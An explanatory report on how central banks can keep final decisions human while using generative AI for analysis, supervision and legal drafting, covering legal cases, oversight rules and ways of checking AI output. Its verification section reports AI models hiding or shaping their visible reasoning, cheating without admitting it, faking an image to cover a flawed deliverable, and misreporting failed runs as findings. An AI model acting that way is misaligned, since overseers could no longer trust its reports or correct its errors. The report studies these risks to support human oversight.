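# Keeping final decisions human when central banks use generative AI in analysis and legal work

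## What central banks decide and where generative AI enters the work

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's currency and sets its short-term interest rates. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, write financial regulations and run payment systems. Much of the staff's work is reading reports, compiling statistics, drafting memos and checking legal texts so that a few senior officials can make decisions. Generative AI, which is software that produces new text, code or images from patterns learned from existing data, now does part of that reading and drafting. The most relevant kind here is the language model, which reads and writes text and powers chatbots and drafting assistants.

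Central banks that use generative AI say that people still make the decisions. In *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, a speech by a member of the US central bank's governing board, Waller (2026) said that the tool handles the volume and the first pass, and "The human makes the decisions." A final decision commits the institution, for example through a vote or a signature. Work that informs a decision without committing the institution is decision support, and nearly all the AI is used there. Whether people really make the decisions therefore depends a good deal on what happens to a paper before it reaches the person who signs it.

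### Four kinds of output

Central banks are best known for setting interest rates. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) does this at eight scheduled meetings a year. Its voters are the seven members of the Board of Governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents. They vote on a short text. Economists prepare forecasts, charts and briefings for them beforehand, and the voters do not rebuild these from the raw data.

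A supervisory measure binds a single bank and may require it, for example, to hold more capital or repair its computer systems. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervised 113 banking groups in January 2025. If on-site inspectors find severe weaknesses, the ECB can impose legally binding measures, and it can start enforcement if the bank leaves old faults unrepaired. A bank that disagrees with a decision can ask an internal panel, the Administrative Board of Review, to review it. The panel gave five opinions in 2025 and each time proposed a new decision identical in content to the old one. Banks can also go to court, so the written reasons for a measure have to withstand a legal challenge.

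Rules bind a whole class of institutions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors publishes a proposed regulation, takes public comments and then issues the final text. Central banks also write guides, interpretations and legal opinions about the rules, many of which outsiders never see. A legal opinion may not be formally binding, but a department will usually stop if its own lawyers write that it lacks the power to act.

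Central banks also produce analysis, such as forecasts, research papers, statistics and reports on financial stability, some for internal readers and some for publication. This analysis is not binding, but rate decisions, supervisory measures and rules all rely on it, so an error in the analysis can lead to errors in any of them.

### One paper from raw data to signature

Suppose ECB supervisors doubt that a bank could keep its payment services running if its main data centre failed, and want to order it to fix the problem. This example simplifies the process, but it shows how many steps could involve AI.

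Inspectors work from what the bank sends in and what they collect themselves, including recovery plans, test logs, contracts with cloud providers and interview notes, often in several languages. AI can transcribe, translate and sort this material. Athena, an ECB tool, translates supervisory documents and analyses their content, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. If a tool mistranslates a clause or a search misses a test log, later readers have no way of noticing, because they see only the translation or the search results.

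An analyst then turns this material into findings. A language model can summarise the recovery plans, write code to count the failed tests and produce a first draft. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes a system at the Federal Reserve Board that extracts information from banks' annual reports and financial statements.

The lawyer then has to establish that the law allows this order, that the order is proportionate and that the stated reasons would survive a challenge. AI can look up provisions, compare the draft with earlier decisions and suggest wording, but it is known to invent citations. The Bank of Italy and the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies have built a system that finds the relevant European rules on liquidity risk and explains them with examples. The Central Bank of Chile has trained a Spanish-language model to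 track and summarise legal documents on payments.

Managers condense thirty pages of inspection findings into four pages and a cover note, and a language model can do this in seconds. Theshorter version may omit qualifications, such as the one test that succeeded or the inspector's remark that the evidence was thin.

The paper now goes to the ECB's Supervisory Board, which took most of its decisions in 2025 by written procedure. Members normally have at least five working days to consider the text, and the item moves to a meeting only if three or more voting members object. The draft is then adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects. In a written procedure no analyst is present to answer questions, so the paper has to include everything members need to decide. A member who is short of time could have an AI assistant summarize the paper, which is already a summary. AI could also be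 used after the vote, to translate the decision. Of the 113 banking groups, 32 have asked for formal decisions in an official EU language other than English, so the text that binds the bank may be a translation.

By now, the lawyer has checked the law in the paper, the manager has checked that the argument is clear, and the board members have checked whether the measure seems reasonable on the facts in front of them. They may all have worked conscientiously without anyone comparing a sentence in the AI-generated first draft with the test log it describes.

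An interest-rate decision follows a similar route but involves fewer lawyers, and the AI output can be a number. Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, uses language models to track which skills employers ask for in job postings. The National Bank of Romania used OpenAI's ChatGPT and a second model specialised in financial statements to build an index of the tone of financial news. When a chart shows such a series beside official statistics, a committee member cannot tell that a language model produced it unless the analyst adds a note.

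### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text w₁ … wₙ is the product of the terms P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), one for each token given those before it. Developers fit the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to make the tokens that came next in a huge body of text more probable. Further training favours answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Graders can check a sum or a computer program, but they have no access to a bank's unpublished accounts. A model asked for the bank's capital ratio without those accounts may answer "14.2%", because a figure of that size and format usually follows such a question.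 The sentence would read the same if the figure were right. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is an output that states a figure, source, quotation or fact that does not exist. The same calculation produces true and false sentences, so fluency is no evidence that an output is free of fabrication.

Many central banks therefore connect the model to their own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, as Araujo and colleagues explain, a search program finds passages in a fixed collection that are relevant to the user's question, adds them to the question and passes both to the model, which writes the answer. This lowers the risk of fabrication and lets the reader trace a claim to a document. But the search can still miss the passage that matters, and the model can drop a condition or cite a real document for something it does not contain, an error known as misgrounding. Araujo and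 colleagues conclude from supervisory projects that people often have to check the answers for accuracy.

### Use at the Federal Reserve

Accounts of AI at "the Fed" can easily conflate the Reserve Banks with the Board of Governors. The twelve Reserve Banks are regional institutions that provide payment services, examine banks and conduct research. The Board, in Washington, is a federal agency that writes regulations and oversees the Reserve Banks. Waller spoke on 24 February 2026 as the governor responsible for that oversight, and a footnote to his speech specified that "System" meant the Reserve Banks and excluded the Board.

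AI is now part of ordinary office work at the Reserve Banks. Every employee has access to a common internal platform for drafting, summarising and analysing information. Hundreds of software developers have adopted coding assistants, and one told Waller that a two-day task now takes two hours. The Reserve Banks are also switching on AI features in programs that staff already use for legal, risk, procurement and operations work, so employees may encounter AI output without seeking it out. "AI use is not optional," Waller said, and the Reserve Banks are writing basic AI literacy and application into performance goals.

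In Waller's examples, staff facing thick background files for meetings sometimes use the tool to generate key themes. A colleague back from holiday had it summarise and triage everything that had piled up, then went straight to the items that needed her expertise. A person acted at the end in both cases, but the tool had first sorted what that person would read with care, and nobody might have looked at a message that it wrongly ranked as unimportant. Waller listed safeguards, including model validation and human accountability for decisions, but he gave no figure for how often employees open the originals behind a summary. He also said "What gets measured gets done", and the goals he described reward the use of AI, with no mention of checking it.

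The speech contains little about monetary policy, and readers cannot tell from it whether language models influence rate decisions. The background files in the example were explicitly not FOMC material, and Waller wants the Reserve Banks to share technology but remain independent of one another in monetary policy and economic research.

In the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* (2025), the Board reports between 1,001 and 5,000 licences or users for each of several routine tasks, including writing first drafts of documents, summarising long reports and writing computer code. It gives the same range for unlocking smartphones by facial recognition. These figures measure access, so they do not show whether a typical employee drafts with AI every day or tried it once.

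The inventory also lists 38 individual projects, of which 16 are in full use, 7 are pilots and 15 are still in preparation. The Board classes none of them as high-impact and enters "n/a" throughout the column for justifying that judgement. It also leaves out the risk management section, which agencies complete only for high-impact uses. Most of the projects use older kinds of AI that score, sort or forecast. One model, for example, helps rank community banks by risk so that examiners can decide how intensively to inspect them.

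Only two of the 38 count as generative AI: an assistant that answers staff questions about benefits, and a pilot that transcribes and redacts body-camera recordings for the Board's inspector general. Each of the pilot's transcripts carries the label "unverified" until a designated member of the office has reviewed, edited and approved it, which is a sensible control.

The most widespread uses of generative AI are therefore the least documented. Drafting and summarising count as common uses, which agencies need not report project by project, so a draft legal memorandum appears on the same line of the table as a draft staff notice. The inventory also depends on how the Board classifies its systems. The Board reports two systems that help staff process public comments on proposed rules, and it classes both as natural language processing, an older and broader category, although one of them produces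 summaries. The Board states that staff review every comment in full and use the summaries as an aid. The retrieval system for bank documents that Araujo and colleagues attribute to the Board does not appear in the inventory as generative AI, perhaps because it is a research project or because the Board classes it differently.

### What other central banks report

The widest survey of AI use at central banks covered 60 jurisdictions from September to November 2024. It was run by the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum on central bank statistics at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% of respondents used generative AI, mostly for text and code. Only 25% had several AI applications of any kind in regular production, and about a third had a policy on AI use.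 Preliminary results from a new round in early 2026 indicate that most central banks now have at least internal recommendations.

More recent surveys are smaller and cover AI in general. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), about three quarters of 35 institutions used AI in supervision, up from 24.2% a year earlier. Summarisation was the most common use. Such a large increase may partly reflect which institutions answered each year. Risk departments are further behind. In Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* (2026), 39.6% of 48 respondents had no AI in use. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated the effect of AI on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

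Elizabeth McCaul, as a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave an older figure of 14 applications with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and the national supervisors. That figure covers all supervisory technology, not just generative AI. The generative AI projects were then proofs of concept, drawn from more than 40 ideas that supervisors had submitted in 2023.

The SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) is more useful for seeing where institutions use AI. The centre, which trains central bank staff in Asia and the Pacific, approached 33 institutions and heard from 19. Seventeen used AI, broadly defined, and 15 were at least trialling language models. Nine reported AI tools in monetary policy, ten in financial stability and supervision, and five in legal services and compliance. AI of some kind had therefore reached the departments behind every type of decision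 described above. However, only 19 institutions responded, probably those more interested in AI, so the results are not a reliable guide to the region as a whole.

According to NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar*, more than 60% of respondents in a group of ten central banks said AI tools did not yet support core operations. One participant told the organisers, "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people."

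It is much harder to find out whether those people check what the tools give them. The 88% comes from answers to the question "Are you currently using generative AI in your institution?", reproduced in the slides of *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML* (Naudon 2026). A central bank would answer yes whether two economists were trying out a chatbot or every employee had an assistant. The SEACEN respondents' controls included multi-level review of outputs and human-in-the-loop practice, where an AI output has no effect until a person has acted on it. But listing these controls doesn't show whether staff apply them to every document or skip them under deadline. These figures count institutions, departments and licences. Judging whether central banks keep their promise of human decisions would require other measures, such as the share of AI summaries that someone compared with the original,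 or the share of errors that reviewers caught before a paper reached the people who vote on it.

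## What makes a final decision human

"A person decides" can mean three things. A person may hold the authority, because the law or a valid delegation gives that person the power to commit the institution. A person may perform the last act, such as signing an order or casting a vote. Or a person may form the judgment, by weighing the facts and reasons and reaching a conclusion. When people do all the work, all three are usually true. With generative AI, people can keep the authority and perform the last act but no longer form the judgment, without anyone noticing. A central bank could count how many AI summaries its staff compared with the originals and still not know whether a person made the decision.

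A final decision is human if it meets two conditions. The person or body with the authority to decide must reach its own conclusion about what the institution should do and commit the institution to it. A competent person must also have checked and adopted each material finding on which that conclusion rests. A finding is material if the decision might have come out differently without it. In the ECB example, the finding that the bank's recovery tests failed is material, but the finding that the recovery plan runs to 200 pages is not.

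### In the loop and on the loop

A draft supervisory order has a human in the loop because it binds nobody until the board adopts it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A payment system might block suspicious transfers this way because fraud happens faster than an operator can review each transfer. Someone has usually set the rule in advance, such as the risk score that triggers a block, but nobody has decided the individual case. Interest-rate decisions, supervisory measures and regulations take weeks or months to prepare, so speed doesn't justify leaving people only on the loop.

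Both terms describe a person's place in a process, but neither guarantees that the person thinks about the decision. An official who approves every output within seconds is still in the loop. An institution can also be committed by silence, as when the ECB's Governing Council raises no objection to a draft. This is workable because people on the Supervisory Board have already approved the draft. If the board members had only skimmed an AI summary of it, the Governing Council's silence would add no judgment.

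The distinction between decision support and decision-making has the same weakness. A briefing note counts as support, but if officials do whatever it recommends, the note determines the outcome. Courts and governments have already faced versions of both problems.

### Pintarich: a letter that nobody had read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled on whether a computer-generated letter could be a decision if the official who sent it had not read it. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, discussed payment with both men and then keyed some details into a template. The resulting letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Celantano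 did not see the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said the letter was an error and waived only a very small part of the interest.

All three judges read the letter as Pintarich did, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter looked like a decision, but Celantano had reached no conclusion on the waiver, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the power to grant one of that size. The majority rejected the claim because Celantano had not exercised judgment, even though he had the authority and performed the last act.

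Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that an agency should not be able to disown what appears to be a decision by pointing to what its officer had in mind. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets a wrong version back and signs it without checking. He also thought the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process was fast becoming outdated. Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and some statutes explicitly let a computer program decide on an agency's behalf.

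Kerr's worry is practical for a central bank. A commercial bank has to be able to rely on a supervisory order, and it would be strange if the supervisor could withdraw the order by proving that nobody had thought about it. But whether an order binds is a separate question from whether a person made the decision, so an unread order could be legally valid and still break the promise that people make the decisions.

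The ruling is at most a precedent for Australian public bodies, and elsewhere it is only an analogy. The majority described the facts as quite unusual and accepted that its test might not suit every issue. The test also came from a case about a different question. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took it from Justice Finn's reasoning in *Semunigus*, an immigration case. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind. The dispute was over whether he could still change a decision he had signed before new submissions arrived.

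### SCHUFA: a score that counted as the decision

European courts heard a case in which a human institution had made the decision, at least on paper. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether consumers will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

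Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court (CJEU, 2023) held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a credit score, that was itself such a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. If only the lender had made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, there would have been a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ, the refused loan applicant, an explanation of the logic involved, and the lender could not have given one because it generally did not have the information.

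The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that this finding made the score itself a decision. The CJEU named no percentage, so it is unclear how often a lender would have to depart from the scores for them not to count as decisions. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner quickly connected the ruling to AI in general, pointing out that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, much as lenders use credit agencies.

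The ruling applies to only a small part of a central bank's work because the GDPR protects individuals. The CJEU relied on that purpose when it read "decision" broadly. A national central bank in the EU would have to take the ruling into account if it used scores to sort job applicants or to assess a proposed bank director. The ruling does not apply to changes in interest rates or to an order that a commercial bank repair its data centre. The ECB is subject to a separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the CJEU did not interpret in this case.

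SCHUFA is also a useful analogy for the rest of the work, though, because it draws attention to how often officials depart from an AI output, whatever the output is called. A board member who relies on an AI-made ranking of banks but cannot explain it to those banks is in much the same position as OQ's lender.

### The "principal basis" test in the United States

The US government applies a comparable test to its own agencies. OMB, the White House budget office, set it out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in one of six areas, which include civil rights, access to credit and critical infrastructure. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it,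 assess its effects, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. AI can qualify as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid these duties by having someone sign off at the end. AI can also be part of a process without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the result.

The memorandum covers independent regulatory agencies, and the Federal Reserve Board applies it. The Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* describes how it screens each use. Reviewers first ask whether the use is experimental or confined to research. If it is neither, they check it against OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact and then against OMB's definition of high-impact. The plan refers at one point to "the principal basis", where OMB wrote "a principal basis". This may just be loose drafting, since the last step applies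 OMB's own definition, but the difference could matter. If a supervisory finding rested equally on an AI risk score and an inspector's visit, the score would be a principal basis but not the only one.

The test has other limits for a central bank. OMB's six areas are wider than the GDPR in that they cover some effects on companies as well as on individuals, but neither an interest-rate decision nor an order to hold more capital clearly falls within any of them. OMB also exempts basic and applied research, so an economist's AI-built index could escape review as research and later appear in a chart shown to a committee. The memorandum gives outsiders no rights, so a commercial bank could not rely on it to challenge a measure. The Board classed none of its 38 listed projects as high-impact in 2025, but given these limits, that is little evidence of how much weight AI output carries in its policy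 work. On 30 October 2026 the Board published a new version of its compliance plan, the Federal Reserve Board's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*, which uses the administration's current name for AI and is still based on M-25-21.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

EU law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to enable its human overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. The supplier must also enable them to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

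These provisions concern what overseers are able to do, so a system could comply fully even if its users accepted every output unread. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a paper on the legal effect of this wording, argues that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

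None of this applies yet. The European Union postponed the rules on high-risk systems in a regulation signed on 8 July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Suppliers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Annex III includes recruitment software, so Article 14 will probably reach some tools in central banks' personnel departments. Tools that help officials draft rate briefings, supervisory findings or legal opinions do not clearly fall under any of Annex III's headings. Central banks could voluntarily apply the standard to those tools now.

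### Four hard cases

Suppose a governor signs an order drafted by a language model without reading it. If nobody else has checked it, she has supplied authority and a signature but no judgment. If instead she settled the outcome in a meeting that morning and the model only wrote it up, a person did form the judgment, but the text may depart from it, as Celantano's letter departed from what he meant to agree to. She should read at least the operative part and the reasons, because those are what she is committing the institution to.

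Suppose a model reviews forty risks that staff have reported and picks five for a financial stability committee. The members debate the five for two hours and vote. They have exercised real judgment on those five, but the model made the final decision to leave out the other thirty-five, and the minutes will not show that anyone dismissed them. A specialist could fix this by reading the full list and taking responsibility for the selection. The committee could also ask for all forty titles on one page with the model's picks marked, which would take its members a few minutes to read.

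An official who always agrees with the AI is harder to judge, because a very good system would also produce perfect agreement. A longer record helps. Assume that an attentive official would reject 5% of the recommendations and that the cases are independent. The chance of 40 agreements in a row is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so such a run proves little. The chance of 200 in a row is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. After a run that long, either the recommendations are much better than assumed or the official is not really judging them. The central bank could find out which by having a second person decide a sample of the cases without seeing the recommendations. In SCHUFA, the CJEU found the near-automatic refusals sufficient and did not require proof that a particular loan officer had been careless.

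Using AI to correct grammar is usually harmless because the author has already formed the judgment. The definition of an AI system in OMB's memorandum leaves out common products with built-in AI, such as word processors. But small edits can change the meaning of legal and monetary texts. A tool might delete "where possible" from an order to restore payments within four hours because the phrase looks wordy, which would turn a qualified duty into an absolute one. If it shortens "some further increases" to "further increases" in a statement on interest rates, investors may think that policy has changed. Authors keep control of the meaning by reviewing each edit, or by rereading the text if they accept all the edits at once.

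### The objection that officials have always signed staff work

Governors were signing papers written by other people long before language models existed. The Pintarich case shows the same practice. Some months after the disputed letter, Celantano wrote a memorandum with a recommendation on the waiver. A more senior officer approved it, and the trial judge readily treated that approval as a decision to refuse the waiver. If approving a subordinate's memorandum counts as making a decision, why shouldn't approving a model's memorandum?

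The comparison between AI and staff is fair in several respects. Staff also make mistakes, leave things out and slant their memos towards what the governor wants to hear. Kerr's example of the dictated letter supports the objection too, since signing a text without checking it is the same fault whether a person or a machine produced it. Governors have never personally verified every sentence their staff wrote, so it would be unreasonable to demand that they verify every AI-assisted one.

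The comparison fails because Celantano had considered the application before he wrote his memorandum, and the senior officer could have asked him why he recommended what he did. When a model writes the memorandum and nobody checks it, the person who signs is the first who might think about the case. A governor can question the model too, but it generates its answer the same way it generated the memorandum, so the answer may sound plausible without reliably explaining why a test result was left out. A central bank that uses the same model in every department may also repeat the same error in all of them, whereas one analyst's bad habits mostly affect that analyst's files. Unlike a model, an analyst can also be held to account for careless work.

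Governors have always relied on the judgment of their staff, and they can continue to do so if a member of staff checks the AI output and puts it forward as his or her own work. A decision can therefore be human even if the signatory has not personally checked each material finding, provided that some competent person has.

### The minimum conditions

Whoever makes the judgment, whether an analyst assessing one finding or a board deciding the outcome, needs knowledge, time, competence, real alternatives and the power to refuse.

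Knowledge means that officials know what the decision will do, which parts of the paper came from AI, and which of those parts nobody has checked. Celantano did not know what his letter said, and OQ's lender generally could not have known how SCHUFA had reached her score. Officials need access to the documents behind a language model's claims, but they do not need to understand how the model works internally.

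The time an official needs is easy to underestimate because refusing takes much longer than approving. An official with twenty files and one hour has three minutes for each. That is enough to sign, but refusing means finding the fault and explaining it, which could take an afternoon. Under that pressure, even a conscientious official will approve most files. ECB Supervisory Board members normally have five working days, which is generous for one paper but much less so for a dozen.

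Competence means being able to recognise a wrong answer in the relevant field. A lawyer can judge whether an order is proportionate but may be unable to judge the code that counted the failed tests. A committee can rely on the combined competence of its members and staff, as long as at least one of them can judge each material finding.

An official also needs an alternative to choose. If a board paper contains only one fully drafted option, members will hesitate to reject it because they would have nothing else to adopt at that meeting. The paper should at least explain what happens if the board does not act and set out any serious option that the AI or the staff discarded.

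Officials must be able to reject an AI output in practice as well as in law. Article 14 would let overseers disregard an output in any situation, but an official who uses that right may still be worse off for it. If managers treat every rejection as a delay, staff will reject fewer outputs. The Reserve Banks' performance goals, which reward AI use, could have a similar effect unless managers make clear that setting an output aside is also good work.

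Someone can meet all of these conditions and still sign without thinking, and automation bias makes that a serious risk. Meeting them therefore shows only that a human judgment was possible. Their absence is more conclusive, because a central bank cannot credibly claim that a board member judged the evidence in three minutes without access to the sources.

### The Bank of Russia's rule and wider use

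The Bank of Russia does not use AI in its monetary policy discussions or decisions, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia uses AI technologies for analysis*. Its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said after a board meeting in April that the bank uses AI for routine operations and the primary stage of data analysis. She added that AI could not yet replace professionals in analysis.

This rule is simple, and it is much easier to see whether someone has consulted a chatbot in a meeting than whether that person has thought hard enough. But it protects only the last steps. During primary analysis, a person or a program decides which figures deserve a closer look. If a model discards a regional price series as an error, the committee will deliberate without that series even if it uses no AI itself. Nabiullina's statement on decisions was about monetary policy, so it leaves open how far the bank would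 allow AI in supervisory measures or legal opinions.

In its 2025 plan, the Federal Reserve Board combines wider use of AI with review. It encourages AI in writing, coding and research, and expects "supervisor and evaluator agents", AI programs that check the output of other AI, to help detect fabrications. It also describes "human-in-the-loop" policies under which experts evaluate AI use cases before use. This evaluation is worthwhile, but "human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person checks the AI's output during use. An expert may approve a summarising tool that later leaves an important sentence out of a summary, and the omission may go unnoticed if nobody compares the summary with the original.

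The Russian and American approaches have more in common than the public statements suggest, because both allow AI in the analysis behind decisions. A central bank could combine them by keeping AI out of the committee's deliberations and reviewing its use everywhere else. Keeping AI out of deliberations would be more useful if the committee's papers also showed which figures and findings came from AI and which member of staff had checked them.

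## Verifying AI output in economic and supervisory analysis

Staff who present an AI-drafted finding as their own work have to verify it first, which means checking it against something independent of the AI that produced it. Suppose a language model drafts the findings on the bank with the weak data centre and writes that nine of the bank's ten recovery tests failed. Staff can check that claim against the test log or with the inspector who watched the tests, because both are independent of the model. The model's summary of the log is not independent, although it looks like a second document.

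In practice, a check is independent if it would probably give a different result when the model is wrong. Several common ways of reviewing AI text fail this standard.

### Checks that are not independent

Rereading a draft catches contradictions, clumsy sentences and absurd figures. It doesn't catch an error such as "nine failed tests" where the correct number is seven, because both versions read equally well. An experienced supervisor may sense that a number is wrong for that kind of bank because she can compare it with her own knowledge, which is independent of the draft, but this only works for errors that look odd.

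Asking the same model "Are you sure?" does little to verify its answer. The model relies on the same training and documents the second time, and usually on its first answer too, which is now part of its input. If it misread a column heading once, it will probably misread it again. A changed answer is useful because it shows that at least one of the two is wrong, but an unchanged answer may just repeat the mistake.

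Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has found that these steps are becoming a less dependable record of how a model reached its conclusion. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they expected. AISI also tested models for cheating, which means pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when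 asked, and they often left it out of their written reasoning.

AISI studied AI agents that carry out long tasks, so its results don't give an error rate for inspection reports. But they mean an analyst can't take "I compared all ten test logs" as evidence that the model compared them. Visible reasoning still has some value. If it names a page and a formula, the analyst can open the page and redo the calculation. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

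The Federal Reserve Board's plan to have AI agents check other AI agents raises a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* used human evaluators to compare AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's version, and also tried AI judges. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but accepted far too much work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators accepted 6.3% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the AI judge accepted almost three times as many. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while the 3D model remained flawed. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at operating.

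An AI checker can still help if it has the original documents. It could compare every figure in a draft with the test log, and a person could look at each mismatch it reports. Even if it reports none, the analyst has to check the material findings herself.

### Five kinds of error

Errors in AI-assisted analysis differ in how they arise and what it takes to find them. The examples below are invented and continue the case of the recovery tests.

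| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The draft describes a test on 14 March that never took place | Find the source and open it |
| Misgrounding | The draft cites the log for a failed test, but the log records a postponed one | Read the cited passage and the text around it |
| Omission | The draft leaves out the one test that succeeded | Compare the draft with the full document set |
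| Miscalculation | The draft gives an average outage of 6.2 hours, but the logged times average 4.8 | Recompute from the original data |
| Unstable answer | The model rates the weakness "severe" in one run and "moderate" in the next | Rerun the question with changed wording |

These checks apply to a single paper. The central bank can also test a tool on cases with known answers before staff rely on it, to see how often each kind of error occurs.

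Fabrication is the easiest of the five to catch, because anyone who looks for the source will find that it doesn't exist. It may also be getting rarer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. This is one user's impression, but if he is right, reviewers who only look for invented sources will find less and less. Misgrounding takes longer to find, because the document exists, the link works, and the sentence that matters may be in a footnote to the table.

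An omission leaves nothing in the draft to check, so the analyst has to start from the documents. For example, she can list all ten tests before she reads the draft and tick them off as she goes. This becomes impractical for thousands of pages, but she can pick some documents at random and see whether the draft reflects them.

Omission is also a problem in data cleaning. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) describes a two-step approach: a model flags possible outliers in a large data set, and experts then review them. This makes good use of scarce experts, but they see only the records the model flagged. The paper also mentions research that compares such models' results with outliers people had identified by hand, which shows what the models miss. A statistics department could get similar information continuously by adding some randomly chosen unflagged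 records to those the experts review.

Recomputing a result catches wrong arithmetic, unless the analyst just reruns the model's code, but it won't catch a correct calculation of the wrong thing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on its own staff's work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Recomputing the 22% would have confirmed it. A supervisor could make the same mistake by counting cancelled recovery tests as failed ones, so someone who knows the subject has to check what was counted.

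Even strong models can give different answers to the same question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test based on real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to work out California's Medicaid spending on medical transport from the programme's expenditure reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could therefore be between 62.5% and 92.5%, depending on how often it answered the other questions correctly. An analyst who asks a question only once cannot tell whether the model would answer it consistently.

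Consistency matters on much easier questions too. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a set of 544 elementary prompts, such as one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test measures whether a model can solve each task, and slight variations of it, every time. Google reports that leading models have improved significantly on the test over the past six months, but it is also running a competition to collect everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model will answer an easy question correctly.

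Rerunning a question takes little effort, and changing more than a word or two makes the check more useful. The analyst could ask "Which tests succeeded?" after "Which tests failed?", or load the documents in a different order. If the two lists don't add up to ten tests, something is wrong. Even if they do, the model may have misread the log in the same way both times.

### How much checking is enough

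The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any particular model. Suppose an AI tool drafts a paper containing 40 factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that the paper contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

If review catches 80% of the errors, the chance that a given claim is wrong falls from 2% to 0.4%. The chance that a paper with 40 claims still contains at least one error is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. To get that below 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 94% of the errors, and people often catch fewer when most of what they check is correct.

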